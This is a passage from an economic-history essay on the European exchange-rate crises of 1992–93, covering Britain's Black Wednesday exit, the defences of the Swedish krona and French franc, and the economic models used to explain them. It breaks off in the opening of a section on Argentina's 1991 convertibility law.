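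The government chose a central rate of 2.95 marks to the pound and a wide band of 6% on either side, which put the floor just under 2.78 marks. It did not consult the other members about the rate, and the Bundesbank thought it was too high.

Samuel Brittan, a *Financial Times* columnist who had favoured joining the ERM, wrote in a commentary printed with Budd's lecture that he and nearly everyone else on his side had missed two changes. The other members had begun to treat the ERM as a route to a single currency, so they wanted realignments to be small and rare. The mark had also stopped being a suitable currency to follow after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989.

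### Why the peg came to hurt

Germany reunified five days before Britain joined the mechanism. According to Alexis Stenfors of the University of Portsmouth, the West German government had let East Germans swap their marks for West German ones at one to one, and it spent heavily in the east. German inflation approached 5%, and by the summer of 1992 the Bundesbank had raised interest rates to record highs, according to GlobalCapital's *Old Money*.

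Britain needed lower interest rates. Its output fell by 1.4% in 1991 and barely grew in 1992, and unemployment rose from 1.7 million to 2.8 million during its two years in the ERM. The government cut the interest rate from 14% on the day of entry to 10% in May 1992, but underlying inflation, which leaves out mortgage interest, fell faster, from 9.5% to 4%. The real interest rate therefore rose from 4.5% to about 6% in the middle of a recession. Alan Walters, who had been Thatcher's economic adviser, had argued that pegs deepen slumps, and Svensson revived this argument.

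Most British mortgages carried a floating rate, so a rise in interest rates increased household payments almost at once. On a £50,000 mortgage, for example, a one-percentage-point rise added £500 a year. The Conservative party had made home ownership one of its main promises, and Naef (2022), in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, thought the government was never keen enough on the ERM to impose higher mortgage payments on homeowners.

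Traders had already seen evidence of this. Germany raised its rates in December 1991, and the other ERM members followed, but the British government, with an election due within months, did not. Davies defended the decision in his post-mortem, arguing that a rise would have set off protests and might have left the pound weaker if it had made a Conservative defeat look more likely. Budd came to think that this decision and the rate cut in May 1992 eventually made the policy lose its credibility.

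### What ministers promised

After the Conservatives won the April 1992 election, two officials wrote a private paper for the chancellor, Norman Lamont, arguing that Britain had joined at the wrong rate. Britain was importing far more than it exported, even in a recession, and they argued that it could hold the peg only through a long squeeze on wages and prices. They suggested devaluing within the system, persuading Germany to raise the mark's value, or leaving for a while and rejoining at a lower rate. Lamont replied that he broadly agreed, but told them to forget it and asked for a speech making the best possible case for membership. They wrote in it that leaving would bring back inflation, push up interest rates and choke off the recovery. One of the officials, Lamont's speechwriter, describes these events in IPPR's *1992 and all that*.

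Ministers became more emphatic as the pressure grew. In late August, Lamont ruled out devaluation from the Treasury steps. On 10 September, Major said in Glasgow that devaluing would be a betrayal of the country's future. On 15 September, Downing Street put the chance of any realignment at "zero".

Each statement made leaving the peg more politically damaging. A chancellor who has admitted that he might have to devalue can do it and perhaps keep his job, but that is much harder for one who has promised on camera that he never will. The promises should have made traders slower to attack, but they did nothing to make the peg easier to keep. They could deter traders only if ministers seemed more afraid of breaking their word than of raising mortgage payments in a recession, which could also end their careers.

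### The summer of 1992

Obstfeld thought that Danish voters' rejection of the Maastricht Treaty on 2 June may have lowered the cost of leaving the mechanism for governments hoping to join the single currency. Eichengreen and Wyplosz (1993) argued that an attack could be self-fulfilling. A forced devaluation could disqualify a country from the single currency, and its government would then have no reason to continue the austerity it had accepted in order to qualify. It would relax its policies and the currency would stay down.

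The argument fits Italy better than Britain, which had negotiated the right to stay out of the single currency. British ministers had joined the ERM to control inflation and had no such reward to lose. The lira fell to its floor soon after the Danish vote, while the pound came under little pressure for most of the summer.

France was to hold its own referendum on the treaty on 20 September, and the polls were close, so traders knew the plan might fail by that date. In early September the Bundesbank spent more than $4 billion in two days supporting the lira. On 4 and 5 September the Community's finance ministers met in Bath, where Lamont pressed Helmut Schlesinger, the Bundesbank's president, to cut German rates. Schlesinger would say only that he saw no immediate need to raise them, which Lamont described to the press as a firm promise. At a meeting of central bank governors in Basel three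 days later, Schlesinger refused to endorse that description, since a promise about future rates would have limited the Bundesbank's independence. He wanted a realignment instead. While in Basel he spoke to George Soros, who came away convinced that the lira and the pound would soon fall.

On Friday 11 September the selling of lire reached a new peak, and the next day the Bundesbank, with the German finance ministry's agreement, decided to stop buying them. It relied on a 1978 letter in which Otmar Emminger, then its president, had reserved the right to do so. The ERM's rules seemed to guarantee a weak currency unlimited support from the central bank of the strong one, and traders now had reason to doubt that guarantee.

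That Sunday, governments lowered the lira by 3.5% and raised the other ERM currencies by 3.5%, a total devaluation of 7% when markets opened on Monday 14 September. In return, the Bundesbank cut one of its two main lending rates by half a point and the other by a quarter. A committee of officials from all the member countries would normally have met first to review every parity, but the governments skipped that meeting in case it led to a discussion of the franc a week before the French vote. As a result, no other weak currency was devalued with the lira. Bank of England dealers had noted "no real pressure on sterling" as late as 9 September, but on the Monday they wrote that the market now saw the pound as the next candidate for devaluation.

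On Tuesday evening, after the London market had closed, news agencies carried a summary of an interview Schlesinger had given to the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*. In it he said that a wider realignment would have been more effective and that further pressure on currencies was possible. The Bank of England rang the Bundesbank, which replied that nobody had authorised the story.

### 16 September

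The pound fell below its floor in overnight trading. When London opened, the Bank of England openly bought £325 million in the first half-hour so that the market would notice. It bought another £300 million soon afterwards and had spent more than £1 billion by 9:00. Naef found these figures in the Bank's archives, some of them in a note by William Allen, who ran the operation.

At 8:50 Lamont telephoned Major to propose raising interest rates, and Major was not keen. The Bank usually announced changes at 9:45, but the government was still arguing, so the rise from 10% to 12% was not announced until 11:00. Lamont went to look at the screen in his outer office and saw that the pound had not moved. He later said that from that moment he "knew the game was up."

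Lamont wanted to leave the ERM at once, and the Bank also advised this. Major called in three senior ministers, Kenneth Clarke, Michael Heseltine and Douglas Hurd, who all opposed leaving. They met in Admiralty House because 10 Downing Street was under repair. Clarke recalled having no way to follow the market there, though Major and Lamont both deny that they lacked information. Lamont told them that every minute of delay was costing millions. They decided to raise interest rates again, to 15% from the next day, and the Bank announced the rise at 14:15. Selling slowed, but the pound stayed at its ERM floor.

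The Bundesbank bought £100 million and the Bank of France £50 million. Both used British money without disclosing it, so they appeared to be backing the pound themselves. Britain also asked for a temporary suspension of the whole ERM, which was awkward for the French government because it needed the system intact for its referendum that Sunday. The rules obliged the Bank of England to keep buying pounds while Britain was a member. At 16:00 it told the other central banks that Britain was leaving temporarily, and at 19:30 Lamont announced the withdrawal and cancelled the rise in interest rates to 15%.

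### Why the rate rises did not convince

Raising interest rates from 10% to 15% increased the cost of borrowing pounds for a week by only about 0.1% of the amount borrowed, and the pound was soon about 10% below its floor. The increase was too small to deter a one-way bet against the pound. Sweden was charging 500% on the same day.

A rise to 15% could therefore work only as a sign that the government would raise rates further and keep them there. Brittan did not believe traders would have accepted such a promise while unemployment was soaring and output falling, even if the government had made it. The delays also made the government look divided, because ministers had taken all morning to agree on a two-point rise and then agreed on another three points after the first rise failed. At 15%, the household with the £50,000 mortgage would have faced an extra £2,500 a year, so traders could guess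 that the rate would not last long.

Sir Nigel Wicks, a senior Treasury official, wrote in January 1994 that the Treasury had done some contingency planning in the summer of 1992 but had never faced the choice between raising rates and leaving, or asked how much it would spend buying pounds "before throwing in the towel". He added that the French and the Scandinavians learned from this and set their limits in advance. He did not claim that a limit would have changed much before that morning.

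### What the defence cost

The largest published figures for the Bank of England's intervention are gross purchases of pounds, not losses. Naef puts the Bank's spending on Black Wednesday at $22 billion, GlobalCapital gives $28 billion, and The Herald reports that the Bank sold almost $40 billion of foreign currency in August and September together. The Independent reported that when the Treasury papers came out in 2005, Lamont argued that intervention swaps one currency for another and is not a cost. He was right about the gross sums, but the pounds the Bank had bought then lost value.

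Suppose the Bank bought 2.78 billion marks years ago for £1 billion and now sells them for £1 billion to defend the floor. It breaks even. If the pound then falls to 2.50 marks, those marks are worth £1.11 billion, so by selling them the Bank has forgone a gain of £110 million. If it had borrowed the marks instead, it would have to buy them back for £1.11 billion and would lose £110 million in cash.

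One of the Treasury's two main estimates is a trading loss of about £800 million between April and September 1992, according to Central Banking's *Treasury papers reveal Black Wednesday losses*. The better-known £3.3 billion is an opportunity cost, roughly the difference between what the reserves would have been worth if the Bank had never intervened and what they were actually worth later, as Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* explains. If the £3.3 billion includes the trading loss, about £2.5 billion of it is profit that Britain missed by not devaluing while it still had its reserves. The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn* appears to have added the two estimates together, which would count the trading loss twice.

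The £3.3 billion estimate also depends on the date and assumptions used. The Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) gives it as the result of "the most sensible assumptions", measured at February 1994. *The cost of intervention* (2005), another paper in the same Treasury release, gives $4.19 billion for August 1992 to April 1993, while £3.3 billion is equivalent to about $4.9 billion.

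Britain's foreign currency position went from $18 billion in credit to $16 billion in debt, but the official figures published at the time showed a loss of only $2 billion. The Bank had obtained about $12.5 billion through secret forward swaps, in which it received foreign currency at once and promised to return it later. Lamont grew anxious about the concealment, but his office saw no way to end it except by quietly buying the currency back, because the government would have had to explain any open borrowing.

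### Could Britain have held on?

Britain owed more foreign currency than it held, so its reserves had in effect run out, as in Krugman's 1979 model, but the Bank of England was still buying pounds with borrowed money. Britain's credit was good enough that it could probably have borrowed more. But only the Bundesbank could create marks without limit, and Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to Schlesinger afterwards that the Bundesbank had clearly signalled it was unwilling to buy pounds on its own account. Budd thought other members might have helped more if Britain had done something to persuade them, presumably by raising interest rates earlier.

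The government could technically have held the interest rate at 15%. With underlying inflation at 4%, that would have meant a real interest rate of 11% in an economy that had hardly begun to recover. Even Budd, the warmest defender of Britain's time in the ERM, thinks the further fall in inflation from staying at 2.95 marks would not have justified the extra unemployment. Britain's exit is therefore much closer to Obstfeld's escape clause model, in which a government chooses to leave a peg when keeping it would do more harm than leaving, than to Krugman's model, in which a peg collapses because reserves run out.

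It is harder to say whether the attack was self-fulfilling. Naef built a daily index of pressure on the pound from exchange rates, interest rates and central bank purchases. The index was unremarkable until Schlesinger's interview, then jumped to the highest reading for any European currency in about 3,200 trading days. Using German interest rates, the dollar and the pressure on four other currencies, he estimated that pressure on the pound would have been substantial but much lower without the interview. He concluded in *A small remark with big consequences* (2022) that Britain could have stayed in the mechanism.

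His estimate probably overstates the effect of one interview. The index counts the Bank's purchases and the two rate rises as pressure, so the reading for 16 September partly measures the government's own reaction. A model fitted to months when the peg held is also a poor guide to how close it was to breaking. Even if Schlesinger told traders nothing new, as other commentators have argued, the interview let every trader know that all the others had read it, and in models like those Obstfeld, Morris and Shin built, that can be enough to start an attack.

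In *Speculative Attacks on Pegged Exchange Rates* (1994), Barry Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz found few significant differences in the main economic variables between ERM crises and calm periods. This is what one would expect if market sentiment determined the timing of crises, but it is also consistent with strains that those variables do not capture, such as a government's fear of angering homeowners by raising interest rates.

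Krugman's test is whether an equally strong attack would have worked much earlier. In the autumn of 1991 Lamont could still boast that inflation was falling and that the gap between British and German interest rates was the smallest in ten years. Opposition to the peg grew loud only the following summer, as unemployment rose and no recovery came. So the peg was probably weakening throughout 1992, as in Krugman's version, and it had become vulnerable well before it fell.

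### The wrong rate or the wrong anchor

Lamont's two officials thought the peg failed because Britain had joined at too high a rate, and the pound's fall to between 2.25 and 2.50 marks after leaving the mechanism seems to support them. But from 1997 the pound settled again around its entry rate of 2.95 marks, and it was still there when Budd spoke in 2004. The Treasury officials who wrote the post-mortems also rejected the view that the entry rate was to blame. Lawson, who had been criticised for holding the pound down at 3 marks in 1988, asked how 2.95 could be much too high only two years later.

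Derek Scott, an economist who later advised Tony Blair, replied in another commentary on Budd's lecture that the right exchange rate for a currency changes, sometimes quickly. British prices had risen faster than German ones between 1988 and 1990, so at an unchanged exchange rate British goods became more expensive relative to German goods. By Scott's reasoning, the pound's return to 2.95 marks years later, in a different economy, does not show that the rate suited Britain in 1992.

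Britain's own circumstances better explain why its government gave up the peg within a day than the rival explanation, German policy and the referendums. Britain had joined late, at a rate the Bundesbank disliked, and its voters felt every rise in interest rates immediately. German policy and the referendums do explain why so many currencies came under attack in the same few weeks. But France faced the same German interest rates, held its own referendum, and kept its peg with German help that Britain did not get.

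Budd believed that if Germany had revalued the mark, Britain would have stayed in the mechanism and done worse than it did by leaving.

### After the exit

The government cut interest rates to 7% by the end of 1992 and to 5.25% in February 1994. The economy recovered in 1993 and 1994, and unemployment peaked at a little under 3 million and then fell for years. Underlying inflation was below 3.5% by January 1993 and had not risen above that when Budd gave his lecture. Almost everything in Lamont's speech turned out to be wrong, as his speechwriter admits. The Treasury's *The Exchange Rate* (2005), a paper from after the exit, described devaluation as "a blessing in disguise" and already discussed how and when to rejoin.

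On 8 October 1992 Lamont wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government would replace the peg with a published inflation target, and that the chancellor and the governor of the Bank would meet every month to discuss interest rates. In 1997 a new government let the Bank set rates. Budd argues that the target could succeed because two painful years in the ERM had brought inflation down, and that no British government would have kept policy so tight without the peg. Tim Congdon, an economist who favoured money-supply targets, replied that Britain had cut inflation from over 20% to 5% between the mid-1970s and 1985 without a peg, and had kept it low since 1992 without one, so it could have managed without one in between.

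Budd conceded that the episode was a classic case of time inconsistency. Inflation expectations had fallen because people believed Britain would stay in the ERM, and then it left. He warned that investors might remember this if a British government tried the same thing again.

Ministers' promises had made leaving the mechanism more damaging, and most of the damage fell on the ministers themselves. At Admiralty House, Major had predicted calls for Lamont's resignation and for his own. He wrote a letter of resignation to the Queen, but a senior colleague talked him out of sending it. Lamont lost his job eight months later. The Conservatives, who had won four elections in a row partly on their reputation for managing the economy, lost the next one in 1997.

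## Sweden and France, 1992–1993: two determined defences

On 16 September 1992, the day Britain left the ERM, Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, was charging 500% for overnight loans. Sweden kept its peg that day but lost it two months later. France got through the same weeks without devaluing, and still had not devalued in August 1993, when ERM members widened the system's exchange-rate bands to stop a heavier attack. Both governments had shown that they would accept a good deal of pain to defend their currencies, but traders attacked them again.

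### The krona in September 1992

Sweden belonged to neither the European Community nor the ERM. In May 1991 it unilaterally pegged the krona to the European Currency Unit (ECU), a basket of Community currencies, so no other central bank had a duty to buy kronor. The government thought the peg would strengthen its long-term credibility on inflation. It also wanted to join the Community, and holding the peg would help show that Sweden was fit for membership. Norway and Finland took the same approach.

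Obstfeld describes a Swedish economy in poor shape to defend its currency peg. Unemployment had averaged 2.4% from 1982 to 1991 and was 5.3% in 1992. The budget had gone from an average surplus of 2.5% of national output in 1987–91 to a deficit of 7.1%, and parliament seemed far from agreeing on cuts. Ailing banks could not bear high interest rates and were already costing the treasury money. Swedish goods had become more expensive relative to foreign ones since the end of 1990, and the switch from a trade-weighted basket to an ECU peg made this worse. The new peg left Sweden more exposed to the dollar, which fell in 1992 and made Swedish goods more expensive for anyone paying in dollars.

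Krona interest rates rose slightly after the Danish vote in June and then sharply over the summer. The Riksbank began raising the rate it charged banks on 24 July, although its reserves had barely changed. Finland let the markka float on 8 September, and selling shifted to the krona. The Riksbank borrowed foreign currency and sold it, and by 16 September it had raised its overnight rate to 500%.

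The market calmed after politicians agreed to cut public spending. Interest rates fell, and the Riksbank's reserves grew again. The bank also sold more foreign currency forward, agreeing to deliver it later at a price fixed in advance. It would lose money on these contracts if the krona fell, and Obstfeld thought it may have signed them to show its resolve.

Even at the 500% rate, borrowing kronor for one night cost only about 1.4%, so it is not obvious why the rate should have helped. Drazen (2003), in *Interest Rate Defense against Speculative Attack as a Signal*, argued that the borrowing cost is too small to explain why such defences succeed, and that traders respond mainly to what they learn from them. As in the probing attacks that Krugman described, a government that holds its peg through a terrible week shows traders how stubborn it is, so they expect it to hold again in the same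 conditions. A few days of very high rates can therefore bring months of calm. Drazen added that this works only if the bad times are temporary. Building a reputation at the start of a long slump is wasted effort, and he thought Britain in the early 1990s had been in that position.

### Why the second defence was weaker

Heavy selling of kronor resumed in mid-November. This time the Riksbank raised interest rates only a little and defended the krona mainly by selling foreign currency. It sterilised most of these sales, which kept kronor cheap to borrow. In six days it sold foreign currency worth more than 160 billion kronor, or over 18,000 kronor for every person in the country. It let the krona float on 19 November.

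In the published figures, the collapse of Sweden's peg looks like Krugman's 1979 model, because the Riksbank's reserves and forward contracts together came to roughly zero as the peg fell. Obstfeld pointed out that this was a coincidence of accounting. In September the Riksbank had obtained foreign currency that Sweden's National Debt Office had borrowed in the market, and the accounts recorded this as a debt between two Swedish agencies. If that debt is counted, Sweden's reserves were arguably already below zero by the end of November. The government could have borrowed more or returned to a 500% interest rate, but chose not to.

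Obstfeld gives two reasons why Sweden stopped defending its peg. Economic pain accumulates, and the government had taken all it could in August and September. It also had less to gain by enduring more. Britain and Italy had left the ERM and Spain had devalued, so a Swedish devaluation would no longer stand out, and Sweden had little left to prove about its fitness to join the Community. The narrow French vote for the Maastricht Treaty had also put the future of the whole system in doubt.

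The timing complicates the exit-cost explanation. Britain and Italy left the ERM on the day Sweden imposed the 500% rate, yet the Swedish government kept defending the krona and pushed through spending cuts. So their departure alone was not enough to make Sweden give up. It probably mattered more in November, when the government had to decide whether to go through all of it again for a smaller benefit.

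This also bears on Krugman's reading of Sweden, in which the first attack tested a stubborn government and the second came when conditions had worsened. Swedish unemployment and debt were getting worse, but not by much in eight weeks. The politics around the peg had changed far more than the economy, so if Krugman's account is right, the conditions that worsened must include things like the value of impressing the Community. His account allows for this, since it covers anything that affects a government's willingness to hold on, but including such things makes it harder to test.

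Traders could also learn from how the Riksbank defended the krona in November. Drazen compared the costs of the two main defences. A government that borrows foreign currency and sells it loses little if the peg survives, because it can buy the currency back at the old price, but loses heavily if the peg falls. High interest rates do about the same harm in either case. He therefore expected determined governments with thin reserves to choose high rates, and traders to infer from a steep rise that the government is committed and may be short of reserves. In November Sweden instead risked heavy losses by selling borrowed currency, and traders who remembered September could see that it had not repeated its steep rate rise.

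By Obstfeld's figures, a German who kept money in one-month krona deposits from June 1991 to December 1992 lost 0.12% a year in marks, while mark deposits earned 9.73%. Krona interest rates were far too low to compensate for the risk that the peg would fail, which suggests that traders did not take that risk seriously for most of the period.

### The franc, with German help

France had held its central rate at about 3.35 francs to the mark since January 1987, with a floor at about 3.43. Speculative selling of the franc intensified after the referendum of 20 September 1992, in which 51% of voters approved the Maastricht Treaty. On 23 September the French and German finance ministries and central banks jointly declared that the existing rate was correct. The Bank of France raised its short-term lending rate from 10.5% to 13%, the Bundesbank bought francs in the market, and the selling subsided.

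Britain had announced a 15% rate a week earlier without effect. The French rate was lower, but the Bundesbank, the only central bank that could create marks, was backing the franc, so traders had to judge how much it would spend as well as how much economic pain France would tolerate. France was also easier to help because its inflation was below Germany's and both governments saw their partnership as the core of the single currency project. Most French home-buyers had fixed-rate mortgages, so higher short-term rates did not raise their payments within weeks, as they did in Britain.

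The strain returned in 1993. French output was falling and unemployment rising, and Germany's interest rates were still too high for an economy in recession. In June Edmond Alphandéry, the French economy minister, said publicly that he would meet the Germans to discuss a joint cut in interest rates, and they cancelled the meeting. On 29 July the Bundesbank left its discount rate unchanged, although traders had expected a cut. The next day traders sold so many francs that neither the French nor the German central bank wanted to keep buying them. Ministers met in Brussels that weekend and early on 2 August announced that most ERM currencies could now move 15% either side of their central rates instead of 2.25%. The mark and the Dutch guilder kept the 2.25% band between them.

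French ministers could truthfully say that they had not devalued, since the central rate was still 3.35 francs to the mark. But the Bank of France had undertaken that a mark would never cost more than 3.43 francs, and after 2 August it could cost up to about 3.89. Anyone who had relied on the narrow band now held a currency that could lose another 12% without the government breaking any undertaking. The governments made this weaker promise because they could no longer keep the old one on terms they would accept.

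The wide band worked because it ended the one-way bet against the franc. Central banks no longer had to buy francs at 3.43, so speculators had to sell at the market price, which might already reflect the expected fall. They could then lose money if the franc recovered.

The new rules allowed the French government to cut interest rates sharply and let the franc sink, but it kept rates close to Germany's. The franc fell only a few per cent below its old floor and was back above it by December. The government had given up its formal promise in August but kept the policy behind it. The result was nearly the same as if it had kept the promise, both for holders of francs who waited four months and for the unemployed, who did not get the lower interest rates that a real exit would have allowed.

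Governments lose less credibility when they change a commitment together than when one of them breaks it alone. Lamont had to announce on television that Britain was leaving, whereas all the members agreed to widen the bands in August 1993, so no minister had to admit failure. The governments lost some credibility but kept the system in place.

### How toughness can make a promise less believable

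*Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers* (Drazen and Masson, 1994) showed that it can be wrong to advise a government under attack to be tough, the usual advice, on the grounds that toughness builds a reputation and makes the next attack less likely. The paper opens with a colleague who says he is going to skip dinner to lose weight, and adds that he has not eaten for two days. He has shown willpower, but he is also very hungry, so it is not clear that he has become easier to believe.

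In one model of currency pegs, the government keeps its peg in good times and devalues if unemployment rises above a critical level, which traders do not know exactly. A tougher government tolerates more unemployment, but it too has a limit. Unemployment is persistent, so a defence that raises it this year leaves it higher next year.

An example with invented numbers shows how these assumptions combine. Suppose the government is equally likely to be soft, devaluing when unemployment passes 9%, or tough, devaluing only above 11%. In an ordinary year, unemployment under the peg is equally likely to fall anywhere from 6% to 10%. A soft government would devalue in a quarter of such years and a tough one never, so traders put the chance of devaluation at one in eight. If the government then holds the peg in a bad year, when doing so means unemployment of 9.5%, traders learn that it is tough.

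| Situation | Unemployment next year if the peg holds | Chance of devaluation next year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence, with the government's type unknown | 6% to 10% | 12.5% |
| After the defence, if unemployment falls back to normal | 6% to 10% | 0% |
| After the defence, if unemployment persists | 8% to 12% | 25% |

If the bad year has no lasting effects, the defence works as the usual advice promises. If unemployment persists, the chance of devaluation doubles, even though traders have just learned that the government is the tougher kind. Without that knowledge, the chance in the last row would be 50%, so reputation still helps, but not enough to make up for the damage.

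Masson and Drazen tested this on the gap between French and German interest rates. By interest parity, most of that gap should reflect how much traders fear a devaluation. If only reputation mattered, the gap should shrink as France kept holding its peg. If the state of the economy matters too, tough policy during persistent unemployment can widen it. They found support for the second view. The result shows that traders considered unemployment as well as the government's record, but the gap also moves for other reasons, such as news from Germany, so the result doesn't measure how much of the pressure on the franc came from earlier defences.

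Jeanne's *The Persistence of Unemployment Under a Fixed Exchange Rate Peg* describes a feedback loop in which unemployment makes traders expect a devaluation, that expectation raises interest rates, and higher interest rates raise unemployment further. In the model, the loop makes unemployment higher and longer-lasting under a peg, and a currency crisis can leave it stuck at a high level. Jeanne estimated the model on the franc, including the crisis of 1992–93.

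Survey data from the same crisis offer more direct evidence. Drazen and Stefan Hubrich collected exchange-rate forecasts for different horizons during the 1992–93 ERM crisis and in Brazil between 1994 and 1998, and measured how they changed when a central bank raised its overnight rate. The effect on the exchange-rate forecast for next month was mostly too small to detect, but across horizons, near-term forecasts tended to improve while forecasts for a year ahead or more got worse. Drazen's explanation is that a rate rise persuades people that the government will defend the peg for the next couple of months but also tells them that the peg is in trouble, though he acknowledged that other explanations would fit some of these results. The forecasts also responded less, per percentage point, to very large increases than to moderate ones, which weakens the case for raising rates to 500%.

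The argument fits France better than Sweden. France had ten months between its two crises, with interest rates too high for its economy throughout, which is long enough for a defence to raise unemployment. Sweden had only two months, and its 500% rate did not last long enough to raise unemployment much. Any damage the rate did by November probably came through banks, borrowers and the government's popularity. These also recover slowly, so the same mechanism can work through them, but neither the model nor the French data cover them.

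### Testing whether the attacks were self-fulfilling

Economists cannot observe which pegs would have lasted in 1992 without speculative attacks, so they have looked for indirect evidence, mostly by checking whether the countries that were attacked differed from those that were not.

The broadest attempt was a 1994 study by Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz, which covered 22 countries between 1967 and 1992. They defined a crisis as an unusually large movement in exchange rates, interest rates and reserves, so their list included attacks that a central bank had beaten off. They found few economic differences between crises and calm periods in the ERM, but clear differences outside it. In a 1995 follow-up they also looked at the two years after each crisis. As Krugman summarises it, the governments whose crises had no visible cause did not loosen their policies afterwards either. If traders had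 simply foreseen bad policy, those governments should have loosened theirs.

Krugman accepted that the older models did not fit the ERM crises, but he thought this showed only that the relevant pressures were different ones, such as unemployment, and did not settle whether they were sufficient to cause the crises. He argued that the failure to find looser policy after the pegs broke also contradicted the models of self-fulfilling attacks, which succeed because the government loosens policy once the peg has gone. He suspected that the measurements were poor. The British case supports him, since the government there cut interest rates steeply after leaving the ERM.

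He then examined five of the countries himself: France, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Britain. All five had falling inflation and rising unemployment or below-normal output, and would have chosen lower interest rates without the peg. Italian, Spanish and Swedish goods had also become steadily more expensive relative to German ones. It is therefore hard to argue that nothing was wrong.

France is harder to explain. Its costs had hardly changed relative to Germany's, its inflation and budget deficit were lower, and it had a current account surplus while Germany had a deficit. Many commentators concluded that traders had attacked a healthy currency, but Krugman argued that the peg could produce these figures by harming the French economy. Suppose that France and Germany start out identical, and that Germany then spends heavily on reunification and raises interest rates to contain the inflation. France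 has to match the higher rates without having had the spending, so it goes into a slump. People buy fewer imports, which improves the trade balance, and prices rise more slowly. France's budget deficit is smaller than Germany's because Germany is the one that spent the money. A country can therefore have low inflation and a trade surplus whether its currency is strong or under strain.

Interest rates might have given better warning of the attacks, since they reflect what traders believed. The gap between franc and mark rates combines the expected movement of the franc inside its band with the expected chance that the government will change the band. Andrew Rose and Lars Svensson estimated the first and subtracted it, and found hardly any loss of confidence in the ERM before August 1992. Obstfeld and Rogoff concluded that the attacks must have been improbable events, and asked what large shock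 could otherwise have caused them. Krugman pointed to the Danish and French referendums, which had shown traders that European voters did not share their governments' enthusiasm for a single currency. Those shocks affected the politics behind the pegs and would not appear in economic statistics.

In his 1997 paper, *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling? A Test*, Jeanne tried to test the idea on the franc within a single model. In the model, the government's net benefit from keeping the peg depends on the state of the economy, and is lower the greater the chance of devaluation traders saw a period earlier. Traders don't know whether the government is soft and will devalue whenever the net benefit is negative, or tough and will never devalue.

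Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance the government is soft, that the penalty is six times the chance of devaluation, and that the economic benefit of the peg can turn out up to 1 higher or lower than forecast. If the forecast is 1.5 and traders see no danger, the net benefit is between 0.5 and 2.5, and the government keeps the peg. If traders see a 50% chance of devaluation, the penalty is 3, the net benefit is negative whatever happens, and a soft government devalues. When the forecast is between 1 and 2, either belief is correct once people hold it. Above 2, the only correct belief is that there is no danger, and below 1, it is that the chance of devaluation is 50%. So if the economy slowly gets worse, the expected chance of devaluation will jump from zero to 50% at some point as the forecast falls from 2 to 1, but the state of the economy does not determine exactly when.

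Statisticians can look for a jump of that kind. Jeanne fitted the model to the 1992–93 crisis and found some evidence that self-fulfilling speculation had affected the franc. His approach has an advantage over comparing averages across many countries because it accounts for economic conditions and tests whether they are enough to explain the crisis.

The test is still open to Garber's objection that nobody can observe why traders' expectations change. If their fears jump while unemployment and the trade balance stay the same, the model treats the jump as a change of mood, but traders may have learned something real. For the franc, the obvious candidate is how much help the Bundesbank would give, which no economic series records and which looked very different on 30 July 1993 than in September 1992. A trader who sold francs that day could have been following the crowd, or could have correctly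 concluded that the Germans were no longer willing to support the franc as they had.

The franc's recovery after the bands widened may be the best evidence that the crisis was self-fulfilling. The franc was free to fall to 3.89 per mark, but it returned to its old range within months without any rescue. If the old parity had been badly wrong, the franc should have kept sliding. But the French government had kept interest rates high to bring it back, and unemployment kept rising into 1994. France could hold the rate if it was willing to accept high interest rates and unemployment, but the tests cannot show how long it would have remained willing.

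## Argentina's convertibility law, 1991–2002

Argentina's Congress fixed the price of a dollar by law in 1991. The government had no band to widen, unlike France's, which widened its band and kept its policy when traders sold too many francs in 1993. Over the ten years after the law passed, Argentine households, firms and the state signed dollar contracts that they could honour only if the price held. The peg survived a bank run in 1995 and three years of recession from 1998. It ended in January 2002, within weeks of a second bank run, the president's resignation and a default on the government's debt.

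### One peso to one dollar

After more than a decade of high inflation and several failed rescue plans, Argentina fell into hyperinflation in 1989. Prices almost tripled in July alone. The hyperinflation drove the Radical party from office. In February 1991 prices were still rising by 27% a month, a pace that would multiply them nearly eighteenfold in a year.

Domingo Cavallo, economy minister under the Peronist president Carlos Menem, introduced the Convertibility Law, which Congress approved on 27 March 1991. It required the central bank to sell a dollar to anyone who brought 10,000 australes, then Argentina's currency. A new peso replaced 10,000 australes the following January, so one peso bought one dollar. The central bank had to back the monetary base with foreign reserves, and the government could no longer print money to cover its deficits. The law also banned clauses that raised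 peso payments automatically with inflation, and it made dollar contracts enforceable in court.

The convertibility system was less strict than a textbook currency board. The central bank could back up to about a third of the monetary base with the Argentine government's own dollar bonds. These bonds would keep their dollar value if the peso fell, but only while people trusted the government, and the bank could not hand them to someone who wanted cash. The bank also had no duty to buy dollars at the fixed price, so in principle the peso could rise above a dollar. *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004), a report by the Independent Evaluation Office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), calls the system "currency-board-like". The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, and it supported Argentina through five successive programmes in these years.

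Inflation fell to 2.8% a month by May 1991 and to 3.9% for all of 1994. Output grew by nearly 6% a year on average between 1991 and 1998, and more than $100 billion of net foreign capital arrived between 1992 and 1999. But prices kept rising for two years after Congress fixed the exchange rate, and by the end of 1993 Argentine goods had become over 50% more expensive relative to those of the country's trading partners. The government argued that privatisation and deregulation had made firms productive enough to offset much of this increase, and a decade later economists still disagreed about how much.

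### Debts in dollars, incomes in pesos

Argentine banks took deposits and made loans in dollars. As long as a peso bought a dollar, a borrower who earned pesos faced no visible risk. A shopkeeper who earned 2,000 pesos a month, for example, could make a $600 monthly loan payment with 600 of them.

| Pesos per dollar | Monthly repayment in pesos | Share of the shopkeeper's income |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 600 | 30% |
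| 1.4 | 840 | 42% |
| 3.4 | 2,040 | 102% |

When a business borrows in dollars but its customers pay in pesos, its income does not rise with the price of a dollar, at least not for some time. If it stops repaying the loan, the bank still owes its depositors dollars. Such a bank looks safe on paper because its loans and deposits are both in dollars. The World Bank ranked Argentina's bank regulation second in a 1998 comparison, level with Hong Kong's and behind only Singapore's.

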